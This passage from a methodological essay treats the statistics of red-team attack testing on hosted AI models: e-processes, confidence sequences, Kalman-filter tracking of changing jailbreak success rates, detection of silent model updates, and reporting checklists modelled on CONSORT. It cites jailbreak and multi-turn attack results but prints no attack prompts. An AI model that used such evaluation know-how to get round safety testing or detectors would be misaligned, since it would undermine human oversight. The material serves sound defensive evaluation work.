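The guarantee holds even if the success probability changes between attempts. A provider could patch the target after the tenth attempt and weaken it after the thirtieth, and the attacker could learn from every failure. As long as each attempt's probability of success, given everything that happened before it, is at most 5%, each multiplier averages at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies. The thresholds in the planned designs also remain valid under such changes, because lowering the probability of any attempt only makes successes rarer. But those designs don't allow unplanned looks or extra attempts.

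The words "given the past" matter when attempts are clustered by goal. Against the all-or-nothing target described earlier, a tester who draws a fresh goal each time has a 5% chance of success on every attempt. But if the tester repeats a goal that has already succeeded, the next attempt is certain to succeed, so the claim about every attempt is false even though the average over goals is 5%. To test the average, the tester should use each goal once or combine all the attempts on a goal into one result.

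A rejection shows that the success probability exceeded 5% on at least one attempt, but not which attempt or what the probability is now. Suppose the evidence reaches 22.8 after nine attempts, the provider patches the target, and the next 20 attempts fail, which lowers the evidence to 0.73. The tester can still reject the original claim, but the patched target's success probability may be well below 5%.

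The opposite problem arises when a target becomes vulnerable late in the test. After 50 failures, the evidence is about 0.0002, and it would take nine successes in a row to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues spread the initial stake over many possible starting points, so some bets begin only after the early failures. If the tester puts 1% of the stake on each of the first 100 attempts, five successes in a row are enough.

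If the date of an update is known, the tester can also run a separate e-process for each version, similar to the period adjustments in platform trials. With two versions, raising both thresholds to 40 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. But evidence against the claim for version 1 can't be used as the starting stake for version 2, because the two claims are different. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this rule to the probability of failures that testers have not yet seen. Each newly discovered type of failure reduces that probability and so changes the hypothesis, which means testers have to count the evidence for each hypothesis separately.

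### A confidence sequence for the average rate

A tester who wants to estimate a rate while watching the results can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each attempt. The probability that every interval contains its true value is at least 95%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval contains the true value with this probability only at a sample size fixed in advance.

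When the defence changes, the natural quantity to estimate is the average success probability over the attempts so far. One simple confidence sequence for it, after t attempts, is

observed rate ± [ln 40 / (λt) + λ/8]

The tester chooses the constant λ in advance. The formula comes from an e-process built from bets on the difference between each outcome and its success probability. Each end of the interval uses a threshold of 40, which leaves a 2.5% risk there. The individual probabilities can vary freely, because only their average enters the result.

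With λ = 0.27, the margin is 17.0 percentage points after 100 attempts, 6.8 after 400 and 4.2 after 1,600. These margins are wide for rare successes, since an ordinary interval around a 5% rate has a margin of about 2.1 points after 400 attempts. More elaborate confidence sequences use the variance of the outcomes to give narrower intervals when successes are rare.

The average can hide a recent change. If the success probability is 1% for 300 attempts and 17% for the next 100, the average over all 400 is 5%. An e-process and a confidence sequence can seem to disagree because the e-process tests whether the success probability exceeded the limit on any attempt, while the confidence sequence estimates the average. For example, three successes in the first nine attempts reject the 5% limit, but if the next 91 attempts fail, the observed average is only 3%.

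### The adaptive audits by Zhou and colleagues

Zhou and colleagues test a broader claim than a limit on each attempt. They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs on which the system's average score is below a chosen threshold. The subgroup must make up at least a minimum share of all inputs, which was 5% in their experiments. The procedure runs two e-processes:

1. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup that looks weak, draws a case from it at random and scores the system's answer.
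2. The first e-process tests the claim that the system has no failure mode. If it reaches 20, the system fails the audit.
3. After a set number of observations, usually 40, a second e-process starts. It tests the claim that the auditor is now consistently picking subgroups below the threshold. If it reaches 20, the system passes.

The overall error rate stays at 5% because the two claims can't both be true. The second test has to wait until the budget is spent, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before then, no valid test could reject the second claim more often than its false alarm rate.

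| System | Threshold | Maximum observations | Repeated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers to 448 science questions | 85% | 250 | 100 |
| Language model extracting social information from 81 clinical notes | 83% | 400 | 40 |
| Bird-image classifier with simulated accuracy | 85% | 250 | 40 |

Only the clinical audit used a real system's recorded errors. That system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information, and 11 categories were below the threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given a list of them. Among the adaptive methods, the most flexible e-process, which updated its bets and spread them over several starting points, found failure modes most often in all three experiments.

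In the science experiment, an auditor who already knew the location of the failure mode needed only 15 to 25 observations. The paper's headline figure of as few as 20 observations applies only to failing a system. With a threshold of 85%, a correct answer can multiply the evidence for a pass by at most 1/0.85, so the evidence needs at least 19 correct answers in a row after the 40-observation wait to reach 20. Even the fastest pass therefore takes nearly 60 observations. When there was no failure mode, better auditors needed even more because they kept finding the system's weakest areas.

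These experiments don't show whether an e-process saves observations compared with a test of fixed size, because all the auditors used e-processes and could stop early. The adaptive auditors did better than those that sampled according to a plan because they chose better cases. The planned auditors often passed systems that had a failure mode. As with a censored search, a pass shows only that this auditor didn't find a failure, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a pass from a weak auditor as proof that a system is robust.

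Attack testers would also have trouble drawing cases at random from a subgroup of a defined population, as the procedure requires, because attackers write their own cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an audit with generated cases describes the generator's version of the population. The simpler claim about every attempt avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to a population.

### The cost of being able to stop at any time

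When a claim is false, the logarithm of the evidence grows in proportion to the number of attempts, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains. If the true rate is 20% and the tester bets on 20%, the logarithm grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0.842 = 0.14 per attempt. For the evidence to reach 20, its logarithm must reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes at least 21 attempts on average if the test has no length limit.

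The table compares this e-process, limited to 36 attempts, with the two binomial tests of the same 5% claim. To make the comparison fair, the binomial tests also stop at the fourth success, because later attempts cannot change their result.

| Design | Most attempts | Average if rate is 5% | Average if rate is 20% | False alarms at 5% | Detection at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 27 | 26.8 | 18.6 | 4.4% | 82% |
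| Simon's two-stage | 29 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 4.7% | 80% |
| E-process | 36 | 35.6 | 20.6 | 2.3% | 80% |

The e-process needs more attempts than either binomial test, whether or not the claim is true, partly because its actual false alarm rate is less than half of the permitted 5%. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value procedure similarly raised false alarms in 2.2% of studies.

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, explain this cost by showing that e-value tests and clinical adaptive designs are formally equivalent. In an adaptive design, researchers may change the second stage of a trial after seeing the first. The conditional error A is the risk of a false alarm that they may still take in the second stage. With ψ equal to 1 if they finally reject the claim and 0 if they don't, the two stages correspond to two evidence multipliers:

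E₁ = A/α and E₂ = ψ/A

Their product is 1/α after a rejection and zero otherwise, so both methods reject in exactly the same cases.

In Simon's design, for example, if two of the first ten attempts succeed, the tester needs two more successes in the remaining 19 to reject the claim. At a true rate of 5%, the probability of that is 24.5%, so A is 0.245 and the evidence so far is 0.245/0.05 = 4.9. The tester can now replace the 19 attempts with any new test whose false alarm rate is at most 24.5%, such as making 40 more attempts and rejecting the claim if at least four succeed, which has a false alarm rate of 13.8%. The overall guarantee still holds, even though nobody planned the longer second stage.

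If a test ends without a rejection, a typical adaptive design has used its whole 5% allowance, and its evidence drops to zero. An e-process may instead end at 4.9, and another tester can continue from that value later. Brannath and Fischer show that testers can often make e-value tests more powerful by using the rest of the allowance, but doing so gives up some of this flexibility.

For a short test of one attack, Simon's design is therefore usually the better choice. An e-process needs more attempts, but it is worth using when nobody knows in advance how long the test will last, such as when testers keep attacking a public service until their time or access runs out.

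## Labour force surveys and a service that keeps changing

Testers who attack a public service for months usually want to know whether it is getting harder to break. They have to estimate a changing success rate from a few dozen attempts a week, and they may change their judge, attacks or software in the meantime. Statistical offices have a similar problem with unemployment, which they estimate every month from interviews with a small share of households. They too occasionally change their methods, by redesigning the questionnaire or the way they collect answers.

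The Dutch Labour Force Survey is a well-documented case. Van den Brakel and Krieg (2015) analysed it for Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, in *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities*.

### Rotating panels

Dutch interviewers question each household five times, at three-month intervals, so each month's sample contains five groups, one for each interview. In this design, called a rotating panel, a fixed share of the sample is replaced at each round and the rest is measured again. In the US Current Population Survey (CPS), households are interviewed for four months, left out for eight and then interviewed for four more, so three-quarters of one month's sample is also in the next month's.

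Repeated measurement makes estimates of change more precise. Suppose a tester runs n attacks once each week, and a share P of them is the same in both weeks. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of one attack in the two weeks. Each weekly rate has a variance of σ²/n. The nP repeated attacks give the two rates a covariance of nPρσ²/n², or Pρσ²/n. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

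Var(change) = 2σ²/n · (1 − Pρ)

With 80% overlap and ρ = 0.6, the term in brackets is 0.52 and the standard error falls by about 28%. The tester would need almost twice as many attacks each week to get the same precision from separate samples. With 100 attacks a week and a success rate near 20%, the standard error of the change is 4.1 percentage points instead of 5.7.

The gain depends on ρ, which ranged from about 0.07 to 0.6 in the browser tests of Claude models. With ρ = 0.07, the same overlap lowers the standard error by only 3%. However, overlap makes the average over both weeks less precise, because repeated attacks add less new information. With ρ = 0.6, the standard error of that average rises by 22%.

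*The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) gives correlations between consecutive monthly CPS estimates of 0.43 for the number of unemployed people and 0.71 for the number of employed people. These figures already include the effect of partial overlap, so they replace Pρ. The standard error of a monthly change is then 25% lower for unemployment and 46% lower for employment than with independent samples.

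### Rotation-group bias

In the Dutch survey, households in their second to fifth interviews report systematically less unemployment than households in their first. Statisticians call such differences rotation-group bias. Van den Brakel and Krieg attribute it to causes including people dropping out, shorter questionnaires in later interviews, the switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews, and the effect of having been interviewed before.

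An attack test can have a similar bias if the defender learns from attacks it has seen. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied jailbreak detectors on data from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because the attacks had changed. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This suggests that defences can adapt quickly to attacks that keep circulating, though the experiment did not measure how much a tester's own attacks help a defender.

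Suppose fresh attacks succeed 20% of the time and attacks the provider has seen succeed 12% of the time. A tester starts with 100 fresh attacks and replaces a fifth of them each week. The first week's success rate is 20%. From the second week on, four-fifths of the attacks are repeats and the rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 12% = 13.6%. The target appears to have improved by 6.4 points, although its resistance to new attacks hasn't changed.

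The tester can measure this bias by comparing fresh and repeated attacks in the same week, as with the held-out attacks described earlier, provided that the tester randomly assigns the week in which each attack enters the panel.

The Dutch analysts had to choose one group as the benchmark, because the survey alone cannot show which interview gives the right level. They assumed that the first interview was unbiased. Fresh attacks are the natural benchmark for estimating how well a service resists attacks its provider hasn't seen. Repeated attacks may be more relevant to someone worried about public jailbreaks.

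Once the panel has a stable mix, a constant bias cancels out of week-to-week changes. But the Dutch bias grew when unemployment fell, so van den Brakel and Krieg let it vary over time in their model.

### A state-space model

A state-space model combines an equation for how a hidden quantity moves with an equation for how the measurements depend on it. In the Dutch model, the unemployment estimate from interview group j in month t is

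estimateⱼₜ = true levelₜ + group biasⱼₜ + stepⱼ · (new design) + sampling errorⱼₜ

The true level consists of a smooth trend with a slowly changing slope, a seasonal pattern and random variation. The first group's bias is zero. The other groups' biases follow random walks, so each month's value is the previous one plus a random change. The term "new design" switches from 0 to 1 when a group moves to the redesigned survey. The size of the sampling errors comes from the survey data, and errors from the same households are correlated.

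The model uses earlier months to improve the current estimate. In the two years before the redesign, the monthly estimate of the number of unemployed people had an average standard error of 14,172 when calculated directly from that month's survey and 10,082 with the model. The direct method would have needed about twice as many households to match the model's precision.

A weekly attack test can use a simpler version:

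observed rateₜ = levelₜ + β · (after the update) + sampling errorₜ

levelₜ = levelₜ₋₁ + random changeₜ

The Kalman filter estimates the current rate one week at a time. Let V be the variance of the previous estimate plus the variance of a week's random change, and r the sampling variance of the new rate. Then

K = V/(V + r)

new estimate = old estimate + K · (observed rate − old estimate)

The variance of the new estimate is (1 − K)V. If the sample is small, r is large and the estimate moves only slightly towards the new rate.

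Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts a week with fresh attacks, and the provider announces an update between the fourth and fifth weeks. The tester assumes that, apart from the update, the weekly change in the success rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The sampling variances below assume success rates of 22% before the update and 10% after it.

| Week | Successes in 50 | Raw rate | All weeks so far, pooled | Model with a step | Model without a step |
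|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 13 | 26% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 18% | 21.3% | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| 4 | 12 | 24% | 22.0% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| 5 | 6 | 12% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 17.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 8% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| 7 | 7 | 14% | 17.4% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| 8 | 3 | 6% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 10.8% |

In week 2, for example, the sampling variance is 34.3 (in squared percentage points), so V is 34.3 + 4 = 38.3 and K is 0.53. The observed rate is 6 points above the old estimate, so the estimate rises by 0.53 × 6 = 3.2 points.

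The raw rates fluctuate from week to week, and the pooled rate of 16% describes neither version. Without a step, the model treats the update as ordinary drift, so its estimate takes weeks to adjust. With a step of unknown size, the estimate starts afresh in week 5 and then becomes more precise. By week 8, its standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the raw rate. Pooling only the four weeks after the update gives 10% with a standard error of 2.1 points, but assumes the rate didn't drift.

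Eight weeks of data are too few to estimate the amount of drift, so the tester has to assume a value, and that choice affects the results. The Dutch analysts could estimate the drift in their survey from years of monthly data. When successes are rare, the tester should also model the log odds of success and treat the counts as binomial.

### A step or a real shift

The estimated step is −11.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −21 to −2. It is the estimate for week 5 that also uses the later weeks, 10.4%, minus the level projected from the first four weeks, 22.1%.

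If the tester also switched to a stricter judge in week 5, the data would contain only the sum of the two effects. The update could account for the whole fall, or for 5 points of it and the judge for the other 6.7, and both explanations would fit every weekly count equally well. Testing for another year with the new judge would not separate the two effects. The same problem would arise if attackers happened to get worse in the week of the update, because the step would include that change too.

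The Dutch survey had this problem in 2010, when Statistics Netherlands moved many first interviews from face-to-face to telephone and shortened the questionnaire. To measure the effect, it ran the old and new first interviews in parallel for six months, with separate samples of more than 16,000 responding households each. The new design's unemployment estimate was 55,000 higher on average, with a standard error of 17,000.

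| Source of the estimate | Step in the first group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | 55,000 | 17,000 |
| Time series model without the parallel run | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| Both combined | 43,000 | 10,000 |

The three estimates are compatible given their errors, but they lead to different unemployment figures. In the last year of data, the model's estimate of unemployment on the old definition was about 452,000 when the step was estimated within the model and about 434,000 when it was fixed at 55,000. Checks of the model's fit could not show which was right, because a larger step and a lower trend predict almost the same survey results.

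Statistics Netherlands took the results of the parallel run as given, partly because this produced the smoothest transition and the continued fall in unemployment that labour market experts expected. This is understandable for an official series, but it treats an estimate with a standard error of 17,000 as exact. It would also be risky in an attack test, because a provider could choose the adjustment that continued a favourable trend. Combining both sources and keeping their uncertainty seems safer.

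Outside information can help separate a step from a real shift. The Dutch analysts tried adding the number of people registered at the employment office, which moved closely with the survey's trend. They decided against it because a change in benefit rules could alter registrations without any change in unemployment, and simulations showed that the model would adjust to such a break too slowly.

An attack tester can keep an open model on their own computer and run the same attacks on it every week. Nobody else can update that model, so a sudden change in the attack success rate on it points to the attacks, judge or test software. If only the hosted model's rate changes, the provider is a more likely cause. This check doesn't cover problems specific to the hosted service, such as blocked accounts.

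Sometimes nobody can plan a parallel run. *Estimating monthly labour force figures during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Netherlands* (van den Brakel, Souren and Krieg, 2022) describes how face-to-face interviewing stopped just as the labour market was under strain. An emergency patch to an AI service creates the same difficulty if the provider withdraws the old version immediately.

A single step also assumes that the change has a constant effect, as *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (2010) states for survey redesigns. Attackers may find a way around a patch after a few weeks, so a tester may need a step that shrinks over time.

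### The parallel survey before the 1994 US redesign

A parallel run can introduce its own bias. Before the US government changed the questionnaire and collection methods of the CPS in January 1994, it tested both changes on a separate sample of 12,000 households. The results suggested that the redesign would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points.

In January 1994, the two surveys swapped methods. If the new method had caused the difference, the parallel survey should then have given the lower rate, but it still gave the higher one.

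Let m be the effect of the new method and s the effect of anything else that distinguished the parallel survey. The gap between the parallel survey and the CPS is then

before the swap: s + m

after the swap: s − m

Half the sum of the gaps gives s, and half their difference gives m. Polivka and Miller estimated s at 0.41 points and m at 0.079, with a standard error of 0.076 for m. Almost all of the apparent effect of the redesign therefore came from the parallel survey itself. One reason, supervisors suggested, was that its interviewers had fewer cases and more time to pursue people who hadn't responded.

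This calculation assumes that the two effects can be added together and that neither changed after the swap. The data cannot confirm these assumptions, but a separate analysis based on payroll employment and unemployment insurance claims also estimated the effect of the new methods and weights at about 0.08 points.

Attack testers can use the same design when they introduce new test software. Suppose team B uses the new software and gets a success rate 6 points higher than team A gets with the old software. The teams then swap software, and B's rate is still 4 points higher. The team effect is therefore 5 points and the software effect 1 point. Without the swap, the testers would have attributed all 6 points to the software.

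A small overall effect can also hide larger effects on particular groups. The new CPS methods raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by 69% and increased the share of unemployed people classified as returning to the job market by 31%. An attack tester who changes software should likewise compare the results for each type of goal, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the overall rate.

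### How often hosted models change

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the three found substantial changes in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that they compared openly different versions. The study therefore showed that updates could change a model's behaviour, but not how often a model changes while its name stays the same.

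In 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) for more than four months to measure how often they changed. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random and at this rate on every endpoint, a three-month attack test of one endpoint would have about a 19% chance of including at least one change.

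Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. By the rule of three, OpenAI's result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint-year. This assumes that its 19 endpoints changed independently. Of the 37 suspected changes across all providers, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues contacted providers, but none confirmed a change. The researchers counted only very large shifts to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed smaller ones.

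Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. They used a different test and chose relatively cheap endpoints, so the higher figure doesn't show that changes became more frequent. One of the eight matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

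The provider can matter as much as the model. Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 at several providers in November 2025. They detected no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every check at DeepInfra triggered an alarm. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed. Testers who report a success rate for Kimi K2 should therefore say which provider they used.

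Success rates can also change when the provider has not changed the model or its safeguards, because many services put the current date in the system instruction. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that only 52% to 58% of stored jailbreak successes still worked at four random dates outside the plausible range, though some of this loss could be regression to the mean. The effect was smaller at plausible dates. Testers can avoid it by fixing the date wherever the service allows.

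### Testing whether a model is still the same

A model-identity test compares answers to fixed, harmless prompts at two times. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the log probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests because of differences in hardware and server load, so a simple check for equality would give constant false alarms. Their test has four steps:

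1. Collect N answers at each of the two times.
2. Average the log probability of each token at each time, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
3. Shuffle all 2N answers, split them at random into two groups of N and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

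If the model hasn't changed, the time labels are arbitrary and the observed split should look like any other. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

A permutation test can't produce a low p-value when the samples are very small. With three answers at each time, there are 20 possible splits. Even if the two groups don't overlap, the observed split and the one with the groups swapped give differences of the same size, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 10%. With four answers at each time, there are 70 splits and the minimum is 2.9%.

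The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time. If both tokens are equally likely, three new answers will agree by chance 25% of the time, so three answers to one prompt would be a poor test. Ten would agree only 0.2% of the time. In their monitoring, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues combined up to five prompts with three answers each.

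Leshin and colleagues send 800 short requests for each check, convert the answers into vectors and run a permutation test on the distances between them. They combine the p-values from successive checks using e-values, the same kind of evidence measure as in the adaptive audits, so that evidence of small differences can add up over time.

None of these tests can show that a defence is unchanged. A provider could adjust a classifier that screens for harmful requests without affecting the answer to "x", or it could block the account used for attacks but not the one used for monitoring. An alarm doesn't show that the target's vulnerability changed either, since new hardware can trigger one. Identity tests are most useful for dating possible changes, which the tester can then investigate with attacks.

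They also provide a date for the step in a state-space model. If the tester instead places the step at the week with the largest fall in the attack results, chance will make the step look larger than it is.

### How long detection takes

Change-point detection estimates when a series changed. Small samples and small changes both delay detection. In controlled tests by Leshin and colleagues, a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision each triggered an alarm at the next check. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests.

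Rules that reduce false alarms also delay detection. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so they needed at least that long to confirm one.

A standard method for monitoring success rates is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose an attack has succeeded 20% of the time, and the tester wants to know if that rate falls to 10%. The tester starts a score at zero, adds 1 for each failure and subtracts 6 for each success, never letting it fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 30. The points approximate how much more likely each outcome is at 10% than at 20%, and the floor at zero keeps early successes from hiding a later change.

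| Success rate | Average attempts before an alarm | Weeks at 50 attempts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 935 | 19 |
| 15% | 204 | 4 |
| 10% | 78 | 1.6 |
| 0% | 30 | 0.6 |

These averages assume that the score starts at zero and that attempts are independent. A higher alarm threshold would give fewer false alarms but longer delays. Unlike an e-process with a fixed threshold, a CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm if the tester runs it for long enough, so it can only control how often false alarms happen.

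Changes are harder to detect when successes are rare. If an attack's success rate doubles from 1% to 2%, each attempt provides, on average, about a ninth as much evidence of the change as when the rate halves from 20% to 10%. At 50 attempts a week, a tester might not notice for months that a well-defended service had become twice as vulnerable.

Estimating the size of a change can take longer still. In the Dutch survey, the model's estimates of the 2010 steps took about a year to settle without the parallel run. Using the parallel run's result as a starting point cut this to about half a year for the first group.

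## What a report of an attack test should state

Readers can catch many of the errors described so far if the tester publishes the counts, the dates and the stopping rule. Without these, readers can't tell whether a fall in the success rate from 30% to 10% came from a patch, a stricter judge or fewer attempts. Medical researchers had similar trouble interpreting clinical trials, and in 1996 they introduced a checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). The updated version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include.

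### Which items carry over

Many of the items apply to attack tests with little change. Trial researchers define each outcome in full, including how they combine the measurements and when they take them. An attack tester would define success, and state whether the rate counts attempts or goals and how many attempts each goal gets. Trial researchers also report the trial's dates, why it ended, any interim analyses and how they handled missing data. In an attack test, missing data could be attempts that ended in a server error or a blocked account.

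CONSORT also includes a flow diagram, which shows how many participants entered each group, how many received the treatment and how many the researchers analysed. A similar diagram of chats, submissions and successes in the Gray Swan competition would show why its success rates per chat and per submission differ.

Other items apply only in part. Random allocation matters when a test compares attacks or versions, but not when it measures a single success rate. Blinding matters mainly for the people who score the responses. The item on involving patients in the trial has no obvious counterpart. Trial researchers also describe the treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it, which in an attack test could mean publishing a working attack.

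*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020) extends an earlier version of CONSORT to adaptive designs whose possible changes are planned in advance. Researchers report the planned decision rules, when they looked at the data, what they found and what they changed. They list unplanned changes separately and explain whether anyone had seen interim results before those changes were made. Testers who stop early or drop weak attacks can use these items unchanged.

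The extension fits a patch less well because the provider makes the patch, not the tester, and the extension doesn't cover trials that change only because of outside information. Two of its items are still useful. One is a comparison of the patients in different stages of the trial. The equivalent in an attack test is a comparison of the goals attempted before and after the patch. The other item is the confidentiality of interim results, for which a tester should state whether the provider could see the attacks during the test.

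Neither checklist has an item for a disease that changes during the trial, the closest medical counterpart to a changing defence. An attack report should therefore log every known change to the target and state how the estimand treats a patch, which is an intercurrent event for any campaign in progress.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which 25 of 27 CONSORT checklist items were reported more completely in journals that endorse CONSORT than in others. They add that this doesn't prove the checklist was the cause. Endorsing journals may have stricter editors or attract better researchers.

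Randomised experiments give less favourable results. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often neglect. The 243 published trial reports adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points. For 178 published trial protocols, with a similar list, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

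Checking by a specialist worked better. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomised 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight core items and sent the authors specific requests. After revision, these manuscripts averaged 7.01 adequate items, compared with 5.68 for the others. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). Each check took an average of 87 minutes.

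That experiment was small, and Blanco and colleagues had to assume final scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected after review. Even so, a checklist seems to help most when someone competent checks the report against it and sends back specific requests. Companies publish attack results without a journal, so an outside evaluator or a large customer would have to do the checking. A complete report can still describe a poor test, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to grade quality.

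### What testers publish now

Conley and Chang (2026), who work at the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models from five companies for *Proprietary Problems*. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can respond to the model's replies. The report covers several of the items that readers need:

- the models, tested without custom system instructions or content filters
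- the choice of prompts, which favoured ones with high success rates
- the total numbers of prompts and attacks
- the interval method
- the exclusion of results with too few attacks
- a warning that the results are a snapshot

It doesn't give the dates of testing, a log of changes to the models, the judge's error rates or the rule for ending a multi-turn attack. Conley and Chang leave the labelling process out of their analysis.

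Each rate comes with an approximate 95% half-width, the margin on either side in a Wald interval. Multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.16% of the time, and with 466 independent attacks the half-width would be 2.9 points. But each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, and if outcomes in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the half-width rises to 4.9 points. Eight of the 15 models had multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%, so much of the order within this group could be due to chance.

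It is also unclear what the rates estimate. Conley and Chang emphasise that GPT-5.4's success rate rose ninefold, from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% with multi-turn attacks, but the rates for Amazon's three Nova models were 26 to 35 points lower with multi-turn attacks. Extra turns can't make an attacker less successful if the goal, the opening message and the success criterion stay the same. So the two tests must differ in more than the number of turns, and that difference could explain part of the rise for GPT-5.4.

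Conley and Chang also suggest holding back a new release if the success rate for any of the three most effective prompt techniques rises by more than 3 points. They chose this limit because the largest half-width for single prompts was 2.11 points. But that half-width is for all 2,006 prompts, and each technique uses only some of them. The most effective technique had an average success rate of 37.5%. If that is the true rate and each release is tested with 100 new prompts, an unchanged model would exceed the limit about 30% of the time.

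The study shows why a report must state the target's settings. Switching on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the researchers found no mention of such effects in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed.

Developers differ in how much they report. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card gave the attempts, successes and settings for its browser test in enough detail to estimate clustering. But for the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic rounded the rates and didn't make clear what counted as an attempt. The single score that VentureBeat found for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doesn't show how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts.

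NIST's February 2026 guidance covers some of these gaps. It recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, the family that includes the mixed logistic model for retests, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods, but they require more assumptions.

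A month earlier, NIST had released a draft on running and reporting benchmark tests, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and apply the same scoring criteria to every version. Evaluators who adjust their procedure as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

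This guidance helps with the estimand, the interval and the judge. But both NIST documents concern benchmarks, and the Network explicitly excludes red-team testing. Attack testers need additional rules because a provider can block an attack it has seen, whereas a benchmark question doesn't get harder after someone answers it.

### A reporting table

Suppose a tester attacks a hosted assistant for 25 days, with five new goals a day and five attempts on each goal. On day 13, halfway through, the provider adds a classifier. The tester could report this invented test as follows:

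| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of goals on the list for which at least one of five attempts succeeds, separately for each version |
| Target version and dates | Public chat service, default settings, reasoning off. Version 1: 1 to 12 June 2026. Version 2: 14 to 25 June 2026 |
| Log of defence changes | 13 June: new input classifier, according to the provider, which could see all attempts. No other announced changes |
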